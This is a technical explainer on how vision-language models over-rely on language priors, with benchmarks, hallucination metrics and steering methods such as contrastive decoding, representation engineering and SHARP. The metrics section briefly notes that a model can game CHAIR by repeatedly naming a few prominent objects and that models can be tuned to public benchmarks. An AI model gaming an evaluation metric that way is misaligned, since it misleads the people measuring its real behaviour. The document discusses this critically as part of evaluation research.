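# Subspace methods for removing language-prior bias in multimodal models

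## What a language prior is and how it appears in a model's hidden states

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, or sometimes audio, as input. Most of these models were trained on huge collections of text before their developers connected them to an image encoder, and they retain patterns from that text. For example, a model shown a photograph of a banana painted blue and asked its colour might answer "yellow" because that is the likely continuation of the words, regardless of the image. This tendency is the language prior, which much of the literature calls language bias. Subspace methods assume that the tendency corresponds to one or a few directions in the vectors the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers who have estimated those directions can push against, subtract or weaken them while the model runs, without retraining it.

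Even fairly small models often get cases like the banana example right. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, and asked three models of about seven billion parameters "What color is this strawberry?" The models named the colour in the picture 82 to 84% of the time, and their typical error was to name a neighbouring hue. More strikingly, the picture could also override what the models had learned. When they were asked what colour *most* strawberries are, with the blue one in view, their accuracy fell from about 85% to between 38 and 47%.

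The language prior is better thought of as a matter of degree, as the weight a model gives to text relative to the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this weight in six vision-language models by giving them conflicting image and text cues. An ideal observer would trust each cue in proportion to its reliability. As reliability changed, the models shifted toward the more reliable cue, but only at 11 to 82% of the ideal rate, and many answers copied the text.

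### From picture to hidden state

The image encoder is a separate network that cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connector then maps these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives one sequence, with the image tokens first and the question tokens after them. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, a picture takes up 576 tokens.

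At every layer the model holds one vector of activations for each token, and this vector is the token's hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 it has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers revise it in turn. Part of each revision comes from attention, the mechanism by which one token's state draws on the states of others. After the last layer the model normalises the state $h$ of the final token and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

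$$z = W_U\,\sigma(h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the final normalisation. A softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from them.

Researchers can apply the same formula to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This technique, called early decoding, gives a rough view of which answer is ahead at that layer. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed LLaVA-Next a recoloured object and asked about its usual colour, the usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture overtook it in the last few. The leading answer changed at least once across the layers in 58% of colour samples, compared with 11% in another model, Janus-Pro. Early decoding applies a matrix trained for the last layer to middle layers, so it may miss an answer that is present in the hidden state. But where both answers do appear, the hidden states evidently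 carry both the language prior and the visual evidence, so editing them is worth trying.

Image tokens can also carry the language prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes some image tokens whose decoded content supports the usual answer and others whose content supports the correct one. Masking the tokens that support the usual answer reduced prior-driven errors in both model families tested.

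### Where the prior comes from, and how to measure it

The language prior is the distribution $P(y \mid x)$ of answers $y$ given only the text $x$. Researchers usually estimate it with a blind input, which is the same question with the image removed, blanked or corrupted. The model's full answer should follow $P(y \mid x, v)$, which also depends on the image $v$. The prior influences that answer partly because of an imbalance in training data. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that the image-text data developers use to attach an encoder is several orders of magnitude smaller than the text used to train the language model, and that freezing the language model's weights during this step tends to preserve its biases.

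Later training may add to the problem. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, followed LLaVA-1.5 7B through visual instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from triples of image, instruction and model answer. They logged two gains over the model as it stood before the stage began, one with the image and one without:

$$R = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}, \qquad B = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

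The curves for $R$ and $B$ were nearly identical, although $R$ should have diverged from $B$ if the tuning had mainly taught the model to use images. Chen and Li repeated the comparison for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In that case, the text-only gain on the better answers even exceeded the gain with the image. They formally define language bias as $B$.

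The curves may have a less worrying explanation. Most words in a long answer follow from the question and the words before them, so a model that is merely picking up the style of the training answers would improve by about the same amount with and without the picture. $B$ also measures change since a reference model, not the strength of the prior. Chen and Li's results from penalising $B$ are more informative. In instruction tuning, the results were mixed but mostly positive: ScienceQA rose from 66.8 to 69.4 and VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, from 50.1 to 54.0, while RealWorldQA slipped from 55.4 to 54.9 and hallucination scores changed only a little. The effect was larger in DPO. On MMHalBench, where a judge model grades free answers, the share of answers with hallucinations was 0.43 with the penalty and 0.54 for the same training without it. Text-only learning therefore seems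 to do some of the damage, though probably less than the overlapping curves suggest.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

A model that miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog may be following its prior, but it may also be bad at counting or lack the knowledge that dogs normally have four. To rule out such alternatives, *VLind-Bench* (2024) treats an item as a test of the prior only if the model first passes tests of common knowledge, perception and common-sense bias on that item. Most later benchmarks use matched pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered.

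Luo and colleagues built ViLP from 300 questions, each with three generated images. One image fits the answer that the text suggests, $a_{\mathrm{prior}}$, and each of the other two calls for an unlikely answer, $a_{\mathrm{test}}$. They require each test item to have a high $P(a_{\mathrm{prior}} \mid x)$ and a low $P(a_{\mathrm{test}} \mid x)$ given the question $x$ alone, but a high $P(a_{\mathrm{test}} \mid x, v)$ for anyone who also uses the image $v$. Without the images, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.33% of the questions and got none of the unlikely answers. With them, it got 66.17% of the unlikely answers right, compared with 98.33% for people.

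Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked simpler questions and got worse results. They added a leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo and asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count. All five models answered correctly on every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven domains (2.12% for animal legs), and 75.70% of all answers were the usual but wrong answer. A linear classifier on the output of vision encoders reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so the errors seem to arise after the encoder.

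Newer models differ widely on this benchmark. In the results for ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a model family from early 2026, Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4, Gemini 3 Pro 50.6, GPT-5.2 28 and Claude Opus 4.5 21.4. The same four models are within six points of each other on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, so general visual ability does not explain the spread. Developers can also train models to do well on a public benchmark, so testing with new pictures is a useful second check.

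*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the count of one part. In the main comparison, with reasoning switched off, mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on the altered pictures were exactly the usual count. Poor counting would have scattered the errors more widely. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on PriVE-Bench, again with errors that shift towards the prior.

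| Benchmark | Model | Images that fit expectation | Images that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP (Luo and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 66.2% |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.3% | 29.7% |
| VLMBias (Vo and colleagues) | mean of five | 100% | 17.1% |
| PriVE-Bench (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| CounterCount (Alzahrani and colleagues) | mean of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
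| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Calling all of this a *language* prior is not quite accurate, because the image itself often seems to trigger the habit, as when a model recognises a parrot and answers with the usual number of legs. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy barely changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, it rose by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, and accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Words still matter somewhat, since adding the subject's name to the image lowered their models' accuracy by two to six points. But without the image, nothing in "How many legs does this animal have?" indicates a parrot, so $P(y \mid x)$ from a blind input doesn't capture the expectation that caused the error.

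### Why more attention to the image is not enough

Raising a model's attention to image tokens may help when it neglects the picture, but the measured gain is small. There is some support for the approach in the CounterCount tests, where correct answers coincided with 35.2% more attention to the counted parts in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% more in Gemma-3-4B. Alzahrani and colleagues then amplified attention to exactly those parts, using hand-drawn boxes to locate them and keeping the best of twelve settings for each model. This gained 3.3 points on average across 14 open models, against a gap of about 42 points. The search over settings was limited, so a better one may exist, but a user would not have the boxes.

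A study from September 2026 suggests why the gain is small. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave models a caption with a missing word. One reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach"; in the picture the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. The text alone favours volleyball. To find where the answer goes wrong, Fang and colleagues split the task into four stages and probed the first three with yes/no questions:

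1. Does the model detect the evidence? (Is soccer being played in the image?)
2. Does it connect the evidence to the right people? (Are the women playing soccer?)
3. Does it reject the misleading alternative? (Are the women playing volleyball?)
4. Does it complete the caption correctly?

They looked only at items where the model's text-only completion was wrong, and compared cases where the image corrected the error with cases where the error remained. Averaged over four models, scores were 9.8 points lower on detection and 10.7 lower on connection when the error remained, but 33.7 lower on rejection. Gemma 3 4B, for example, detected the soccer-type evidence in 92.9% of the biased cases but rejected the false alternative in only 16.1%. Extra attention to the image does not help much here, because the volleyball is also in the image and the model needs to rule it out for the women.

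The size of the rejection gap should be interpreted with some caution because vision-language models have a known tendency to say "yes". The right answer is mostly "yes" for the first two kinds of probe and "no" for the third, so this tendency alone would lower the rejection scores. However, it does not readily explain why they fall so much further in the biased cases.

Fang and colleagues also scored the strength of the prior. With $\hat{w}$ for the text-only completion and $w^{*}$ for the correct word,

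$$p_{\mathrm{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid x)}{P(\hat{w} \mid x) + P(w^{*} \mid x)}$$

so a score of 0.99 means that the text alone favours the wrong word by about a hundred to one. Over 2,839 items a higher score went with more errors in all five models that they tested. The effect persisted, in a weaker form, where the model had answered every probe correctly: above 0.99, final accuracy was lower by 1.8 to 7.8 points, with some groups as small as 43 items. They then reworded captions so as to weaken the prior and leave the visual content alone ("holding up to her" became "holding in front of her"), and in some cases the final word changed. They selected these pairs for the purpose, so the pairs prove that a prior can tip a decision after the model has passed every visual check, and give no idea of how often it does. Fang and colleagues present the four stages as a way to diagnose errors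 and make no claim that a model works through them in order. They also found the bias harder to provoke in their larger models.

### What the common hallucination benchmarks measure

Papers on steering and projection mostly measure object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image or affirms that it is there. They usually test this on ordinary photographs and seldom use altered pictures as their main test.

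CHAIR compares the object words in a generated caption with a list of what the picture contains. CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated; lower is better for both. If one caption names a bus, a car and a hydrant that isn't there, and another correctly names a dog and a ball, CHAIR_S is 1/2 and CHAIR_I is 1/5. Neither score measures omitted objects or errors in colour, number or relation, and shorter captions lower both. Chen and Li write that a model can also game the metric by repeatedly mentioning a few prominent objects. In their tests, plain DPO beat their own method on AMBER's version of CHAIR (3.0 against 3.5) but hallucinated in far more MMHalBench answers (0.66 against 0.43). CHAIR scores are also hard to compare between papers. For the same LLaVA-1.5-7B, Luo and colleagues report a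 CHAIR_S of 49.1 and a CHAIR_I of 14.8, while Chen and Li report 53.6 and 25.2 on Object HalBench.

POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in an image. The absent objects are either random, popular (common in the image collection), or adversarial (often found with something in the picture). The adversarial questions come closest to testing the language prior, since a model can guess that a picture with a fork also has a knife. But an edit can raise a model's POPE score just by making it answer "no" more often, even if the model uses the image no better. Alzahrani and colleagues excluded yes/no questions from CounterCount to avoid this kind of confusion. POPE also tests only object presence, and it doesn't measure what happens several sentences into a description.

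AMBER has a generative part, which scores free descriptions for hallucinated objects and for how much of the picture they cover, and a discriminative part with yes/no questions on existence, attributes and relations. The coverage score shows whether a model hallucinates less because it describes less of the picture. The other scores have the weaknesses of object matching and yes/no answers. MM-Vet uses open questions that mix recognition, text reading, knowledge, spatial judgement, arithmetic and writing, and a language model grades the replies. Researchers use it mainly to check that an edit has not harmed general ability. Its score does not distinguish correct answers based on the picture from good guesses.

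### The linear algebra

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state for example $i$ with its image, $h_i'$ the state for the same question with a blind input, and $\delta_i = h_i - h_i'$ their difference. The mean-difference vector is the average

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

which equals the average state under one condition minus the average under the other. The two conditions need not be image and no image. Golovanevsky and colleagues kept the picture fixed and took the difference between their "this" and "most" questions.

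Averaging discards the variation between examples. To keep it, we can stack the differences as rows of a matrix $D$ and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD), $D = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ rank them by how much of the data they account for. The first $k$ columns span a subspace of rank $k$, the set of all linear combinations of those $k$ directions. Many analysts first centre the data by subtracting the mean row from every row, and this can change the result completely.

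Two teams with the same data could remove quite different directions if only one centres its differences before the SVD. Suppose the differences are $\delta_1 = (3, 1)$ and $\delta_2 = (1, 3)$, so that their mean is $(2, 2)$. Without centring, the SVD gives singular values 4 and 2. The first direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction of the mean, and it accounts for 16/20 or 80% of the squared length. Centring turns the rows into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The only direction left is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is perpendicular to the mean.

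Removal itself is an orthogonal projection. From here on let $V$ hold only the $k$ chosen columns. The edited state is

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - V V^{\top} h$$

where $V^{\top} h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each chosen direction and $V V^{\top} h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace. With $V = (1, 1)^{\top}/\sqrt{2}$ and $h = (5, 1)$, that part is $(3, 3)$ and the result is $(2, -2)$. Nothing remains along $(1, 1)$, and the extent along $(1, -1)$ is what it was before.

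Steering changes a model's behaviour during use by editing its hidden states, usually by adding a vector. The basic version adds the same vector to every state. For example, subtracting the mean $(2, 2)$ from $(5, 1)$ gives $(3, -1)$, which still has a component along $(1, 1)$. Subtracting it from $(1, 1)$ gives $(-1, -1)$, whereas projection would give zero. Reversing the vector's sign changes the result of steering but not of projection.

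### Contrastive decoding as steering

Before researchers began to edit hidden states against the language prior, they corrected for it in the output scores. Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in late 2023 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. At each step the model runs twice, once with the real image and once with a copy that noise has made nearly unreadable. VCD then combines the two sets of scores, $z$ from the normal run and $z'$ from the blind one:

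$$z_{\mathrm{VCD}} = (1 + \alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z'$$

Suppose that for the blue banana, "yellow" scores 5.0 and "blue" 4.5 in the normal run, and that they score 4.8 and 1.0 in the blind run, where the model has no usable image. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined scores are 5.2 for "yellow" and 8.0 for "blue", so the answer changes to "blue". The subtraction can also raise the score of an absurd word that scores very low in the blind run. To prevent that, VCD considers only tokens whose probability in the normal run is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

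Researchers have since debated which blind input to use. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) argues that adding noise to the whole picture is wasteful and tends to erase helpful priors, since as little as 4.9% of the attention in deep layers may go to the image. It proposes removing only the regions that receive attention at every layer, which it finds by taking the pixel-wise minimum of the layers' attention maps. A separate, geometric objection is that the normal and blind states overlap, so subtracting one from the other can remove useful content they share.

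VCD looks like an operation on words, but it is very nearly an edit of the last hidden state. Leave out the normalisation for a moment, so that $z = W_U h$ and $z' = W_U h'$. Because multiplication by $W_U$ is linear,

$$(1 + \alpha)\,W_U h - \alpha\,W_U h' = W_U\big(h + \alpha\,(h - h')\big)$$

Subtracting the scores therefore has exactly the same effect as shifting the last hidden state by $\alpha$ times the difference between the normal and blind states. With normalisation included, this still holds for the normalised states $\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(h')$, but the unnormalised states need a small correction. Llama-type language models divide each state by its root-mean-square size, $r$ for the normal run and $r'$ for the blind one, and then rescale each coordinate by a fixed factor. Steering before normalisation has to use the vector $h - (r/r')\,h'$. The model then ranks all tokens as VCD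 would, and only the sharpness of the probabilities differs. The filter on implausible tokens has no counterpart in the hidden state and remains a separate step.

So VCD steers with a different vector for every token. This takes extra computation because each new token requires a second run. VCD also acts only after every layer has finished, so it can reorder the candidate words but cannot alter the computation that produced them. Averaging $h - h'$ over many examples instead gives the mean-difference vector, which researchers can compute for any layer and add there, with one addition per token. But this vector isn't fitted to the individual example. The difference that VCD computes for the banana contains some information about blue and yellow, most of which is lost in an average over thousands of unrelated photographs.

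## Representation engineering: finding a direction by contrast

Averaging over unrelated photographs removes details specific to one image, such as the blue and yellow of a banana, but may keep what the photographs have in common. Representation engineering (RepE) relies on this. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe the approach for text-only language models in *Representation Engineering*. They record a model's hidden states under inputs that differ in one respect, such as honesty, extract a direction along which the states differ, and shift the model's states in that direction. The user chooses what to contrast, and a poor choice still produces a direction, but not a useful one. The other steps are the same for honesty, fear or reliance on an image.

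### From prompts to a reading vector

Zou and colleagues call their procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps:

1. **Choose the stimuli.** For a concept such as truthfulness, the model reads texts that vary in it, inside a fixed template ("Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer"). For a function such as lying, it gets the same text under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest one.
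2. **Collect hidden states.** The default is the state of the prompt's last token, from which the model is about to predict its answer. For functions, Zou and colleagues take a state at every token of the response.
3. **Fit a linear model.** They pair the states, subtract one from the other, scale each difference to length one and run principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of centred data. The first principal component is the reading vector $v$. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

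The dot product $h^{\top}v$ then scores how strongly a new state $h$ expresses the concept. PCA does not determine the sign of $v$, so a few labelled examples set it. Labels also help pick the layer.

A researcher could look for the language prior this way by contrasting the same question with and without its image, or two questions about one image, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did. These contrasts isolate different things. Removing the image removes every object and colour in it, so the differences contain everything the image contributes, and the model's reliance on the image is only part of that.

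In the original work, Zou and colleagues ran one small test with images. They applied LAT to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into a shared space, to find directions that separate cartoon faces showing an emotion from neutral ones. At the best of 12 layers, accuracy on 128 test images ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness. So the method can pick up a visual concept, though rather weakly in this case.

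### Pushing, amplifying and removing

Zou and colleagues can steer with the vector, project it out, or add it with the sign that the state already has along it:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h^{\top}v)\,v$$

A coefficient on $v$ sets the strength of the edit. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$, adding $v$ to the states $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ gives $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The signed version subtracts $v$ from the second state because its component along $v$ is negative. This gives $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, which moves the states further apart. Projecting out $v$ gives $(0, 1)$ for both. If positive values along $v$ meant "follows the picture", only plain addition would push both states towards the picture. The signed edit would push a state that already leaned on the prior further towards it, and projection would remove the difference between the two states.

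RepE aims to change behaviour, but a direction that is good for reading a concept can be useless for controlling it. Zou and colleagues showed this in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B with utility, meaning how pleasant a described scenario is. They used five methods to find a utility direction and tested each direction in three ways: classifying scenarios, steering the model's continuations (judged by a sentiment classifier), and projecting the direction out to see whether classification got worse. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier but hardly changed the model's behaviour. The difference between the states for "Love" and "Hate" worked well for classifying and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. PCA had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference between the means of high-utility and low-utility scenarios did best.

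The method therefore comes with few guarantees. After a projection, the concept may still be readable from other directions, because RepE is not designed to achieve linear guardedness, which LEACE guarantees. The first component may also capture something other than the concept. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs scored far below the average, which they attribute to superficial features that the randomly drawn stimuli happened to share. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 13B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 random draws.

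A reading vector also shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues instead tried running each new input under both prompts and adding the difference in activations, much as VCD contrasts two images for each input. The 13B model scored 54.0% on TruthfulQA with this method and 42.4% with the reading vector, but the method required more than three times the computation.

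### Three estimators of the direction

Given the paired differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, a researcher can take their mean, their top SVD direction without centring, or their top SVD direction after centring. The literature uses all three, sometimes under the same name, although they solve different problems.

The mean $\bar\delta$ is the best single shift. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it minimises the average squared distance between a shifted negative state and its positive partner. The proof is short, since for any vector $v$

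$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i - v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i - \bar\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar\delta - v\rVert^2$$

and only the last term depends on $v$. The theorem is about distance between hidden states, and the shift that is best in this sense need not be the one that changes answers most. The uncentred SVD finds the line through the origin that lies closest to the differences, with each pair free to have its own multiple of the direction, including a negative one. Centring first moves the origin to the mean, so the result describes how the pairs vary around their average.

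To see how the last two relate to the mean, write $\delta_i = \bar\delta + e_i$, where the deviations $e_i$ sum to zero. The SVD of the uncentred differences finds the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix $M$:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^{\top} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top} + \bar\delta\bar\delta^{\top} = C + \bar\delta\bar\delta^{\top}$$

The cross terms vanish because each contains the sum of the $e_i$. What remains is the covariance $C$, which is all that the centred version uses, plus the outer product of the mean with itself. The top direction is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

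$$u^{\top}Mu = u^{\top}Cu + (u^{\top}\bar\delta)^2$$

so the spread and the mean compete for it. We can say how large the mean has to be. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the top direction and the mean, $\lambda$ the largest variance in any direction, and $s^2$ the variance along the mean. The top direction must score at least as well as the mean's own direction, which gives

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{\lambda - s^2}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

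When the squared length of the mean is many times $\lambda$, the leading direction of the uncentred SVD is nearly parallel to the mean. When the squared length is smaller than $\lambda - s^2$, the bound doesn't limit the angle between them, and they can be perpendicular.

Suppose the differences are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their mean is $(3, 0)$, so the mean direction is $(1, 0)$. The matrix $M$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the top direction of the uncentred SVD is also $(1, 0)$. After centring, the rows are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the top direction is $(0, 1)$. If the differences are instead $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the mean direction is still $(1, 0)$, but the diagonal entries of $M$ are 1 and 9, so even the uncentred SVD gives $(0, 1)$.

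| Estimator | Differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) | Differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Uncentred SVD | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Centred SVD | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second case, the SVD would return $(0, 1)$ however many pairs there were, but the mean would become more accurate with more data. With 128 pairs spread like these, the sampling error of the mean along the second axis would be about $3/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.27$, which is small next to a mean of length 1. Contrasts between an image and no image may well resemble the second case, since a photograph of a bus and one of a dog shift the hidden state in very different ways.

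RepE scales each difference to length one, so the average cosine similarity between the differences can be used to check how close the top uncentred direction is to their mean. The squared length of the mean equals this average (counting each vector with itself), and the total variance is one minus that. If the average cosine is 0.8, the bound gives $\sin^2\theta \le 0.2/0.8$, so the top uncentred direction lies within 30 degrees of the mean. If the average is below 0.5, the bound on $\sin^2\theta$ exceeds one and does not limit the angle.

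PCA normally centres its input, which would put RepE in the bottom row of the table. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. Reversal leaves $\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}$ unchanged but brings the mean close to zero, so centring has little effect. If $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ each occur twice, once with the sign reversed, PCA returns $(1, 0)$. Reversing signs does not help in the second example, where the spread is larger than the mean.

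Later descriptions of the method often omit this detail. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, defines LAT with every difference taken as concept minus non-concept. *L2V-CoT* (2025), which uses LAT to transfer step-by-step reasoning from text models to vision-language models, describes the result as a mean over pairs. The library *EasySteer* (2025) offers two versions. Its "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both states, leaving $\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$, which is equivalent to an uncentred SVD of the differences. Its "Diff PCA" works on the differences directly, so it loses the mean if the PCA routine centres them. The library then sets the sign by checking whether positive or negative states project further along $v$ on average. The gap between the two averages is $\bar\delta^{\top}v/\lVert v\rVert$, so when $v$ is perpendicular to the mean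 difference, the gap is zero and the sign is arbitrary.

In a much-cited criticism of RepE, Im and Li point out that PCA cannot find a direction when every pair differs by the same vector, because the differences have no variance. In their data on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the PCA component was nearly perpendicular to the line between positive and negative states, and the mean difference beat PCA on all seven of their multiple-choice datasets. But they define RepE as PCA on differences that all have the same sign. If some of the signs were reversed, PCA would recover a constant difference exactly. Their objection holds for centred differences but only sometimes applies to the original recipe.

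The mean difference has nevertheless become the default. *Representation Engineering* found it best in its utility experiment, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found no evidence in the literature that other aggregation methods do better, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it because it is simpler and well supported. Hybrid methods also exist. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses an SVD to clean the mean displacement, keeping only the part that lies in a subspace of leading eigenvectors.

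Im and Li also found a problem that changing the estimator does not fix. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the right answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability on all seven datasets, by 7 to 53 points. They fitted the vector to move wrong states to right ones, so it pushes states that are already right too far. A vision-language model answers most ordinary questions about pictures correctly, so adding the same vector to every input to counter its language prior carries the same risk.

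### Why contrast might work in a vision-language model

In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) applied LAT to Idefics2-8B, an open vision-language model. They asked it to describe photographs while pretending to be honest or dishonest, fair or unfair, and plotted each token's score along the resulting direction. In a dishonest description of the Golden Gate Bridge, the honesty score fell at the false details, such as an exaggerated length.

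Tian and colleagues start their explanation from the attention matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Each row sums to one, so the vector of all ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the largest possible. They argue that this component dominates the attention output and keeps it stable from layer to layer, and they measured a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the component and the output in every layer. The gap between the first and second eigenvalues shrinks with depth, and they take this to mean that weaker components contribute more in deeper layers. On this account, subtracting the states under two contrasting prompts cancels the dominant component and leaves the weaker ones, which carry the concept.

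The last step is plausible, but it does not need the eigenvectors, because subtraction cancels anything that the two prompts share. The dominant eigenvector has one entry per *token*, whereas a reading vector has one per *hidden dimension*. Alignment with the eigenvector means that different tokens receive similar outputs, but nothing in the argument implies that honesty, or a language prior, occupies a single direction in the hidden space. The derivation also expands $A$ into orthogonal eigenvectors as if it were symmetric, which attention matrices generally are not, especially in language models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones.

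Tian and colleagues visualise a few concepts and show that contrasting prompts leave visible traces in a vision-language model's hidden states. They do not use a hallucination benchmark, so their experiments do not establish whether steering along such traces reduces hallucination. Their motivating problem is also closer to the reverse of the language prior, since they worry about images that override a model's factual knowledge.

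### SHARP: separate vectors for two causes of hallucination

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHARP* on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT. They distinguish hallucinations caused by textual priors from those caused by a misleading prompt, such as a question about a dog's collar when the picture has no dog. For each cause, they had the model answer questions from HaloQuest, a dataset meant to trigger hallucinations, and used GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers right or wrong.

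Logistic regression classifiers trained on the hidden state of the last input token could predict whether the answer would be a hallucination in all three models, with the separation levelling off around layers 10 to 15. The classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of hallucination. This second result is weaker because the two sets contain different kinds of question, so a classifier could succeed by recognising a false premise in the wording without detecting why the model went wrong.

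SHARP presents itself as representation engineering, but it uses the mean difference and no PCA. For each cause, the vector is the average state before a right answer minus the average state before a wrong one, scaled to a standard length. The examples are unpaired. While the model writes, SHARP adds a mixture of the prior vector $v_T$ and the prompt vector $v_C$ at layer 10:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(\beta\,v_T + (1-\beta)\,v_C\big)$$

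with strength $\alpha = 5$. On Qwen-VL the best mixture was near $\beta = 0.4$. Each entry in the table gives the score without and then with SHARP; recall is the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

| Model | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | CHAIR_I (lower is better) | Recall | POPE accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.8 → 34.8 | 15.9 → 10.6 | 77.3 → 59.7 | 75.8 → 76.8 |
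| Qwen-VL | 2.8 → 0.8 | 3.0 → 0.8 | 31.0 → 32.4 | 82.1 → 83.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 35.8 → 31.8 | 12.0 → 9.2 | 59.5 → 61.5 | 79.5 → 82.8 |

The largest improvement was on LLaVA-1.5, but its captions mentioned far fewer of the objects that were really there, even though their average length stayed at 93.4 words. Wu and colleagues write that SHARP reduces hallucination without sacrificing generation quality, which this result does not support. On AMBER, however, the share of the same model's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 51.0 to 39.2%, while coverage rose slightly, from 50.3 to 52.1%. LLaVA-NeXT improved on CHAIR with no loss of recall, though by much less. Qwen-VL's captions average four or five words, which leaves little room for error.

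On LLaVA-NeXT, steering improved POPE accuracy because the model said "yes" to more of the objects that were present. Recall rose from 72.9 to 82.9%, while precision fell from 84.1 to 82.7%. Since half the questions concern absent objects, these figures imply that the steered model also said "yes" to about 17% of absent objects, up from 14%, which is unexpected for a method against hallucination. On the other two models, false affirmations fell. All the figures come from single runs with random sampling, so the one-point gain on LLaVA-1.5 could be noise.

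It is also unclear whether $v_T$ represents a textual prior. It was built from questions that the image cannot answer, where the right response is to say so. A model that answers anyway is probably relying on what is likely in general, so the label has some justification. But the contrast is equally between caution and guessing, and steering towards caution could explain why LLaVA-1.5 named fewer real objects. As a partial check, Wu and colleagues rebuilt $v_T$ from ConflictVis, a dataset of pictures that contradict common sense, and LLaVA-NeXT's adversarial POPE accuracy was again 82.8%. However, they kept the prompt vector in the mixture, and on Qwen-VL either vector alone already beat the unsteered model, so the result may show that the choice of prior data hardly matters. The paper does not apply each vector to the other kind of error, which would test whether the two causes need separate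 vectors.

The side effects on reasoning and speed were small. Scores on MMMU and on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, changed by at most 0.6 points. The time per caption on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for VCD.

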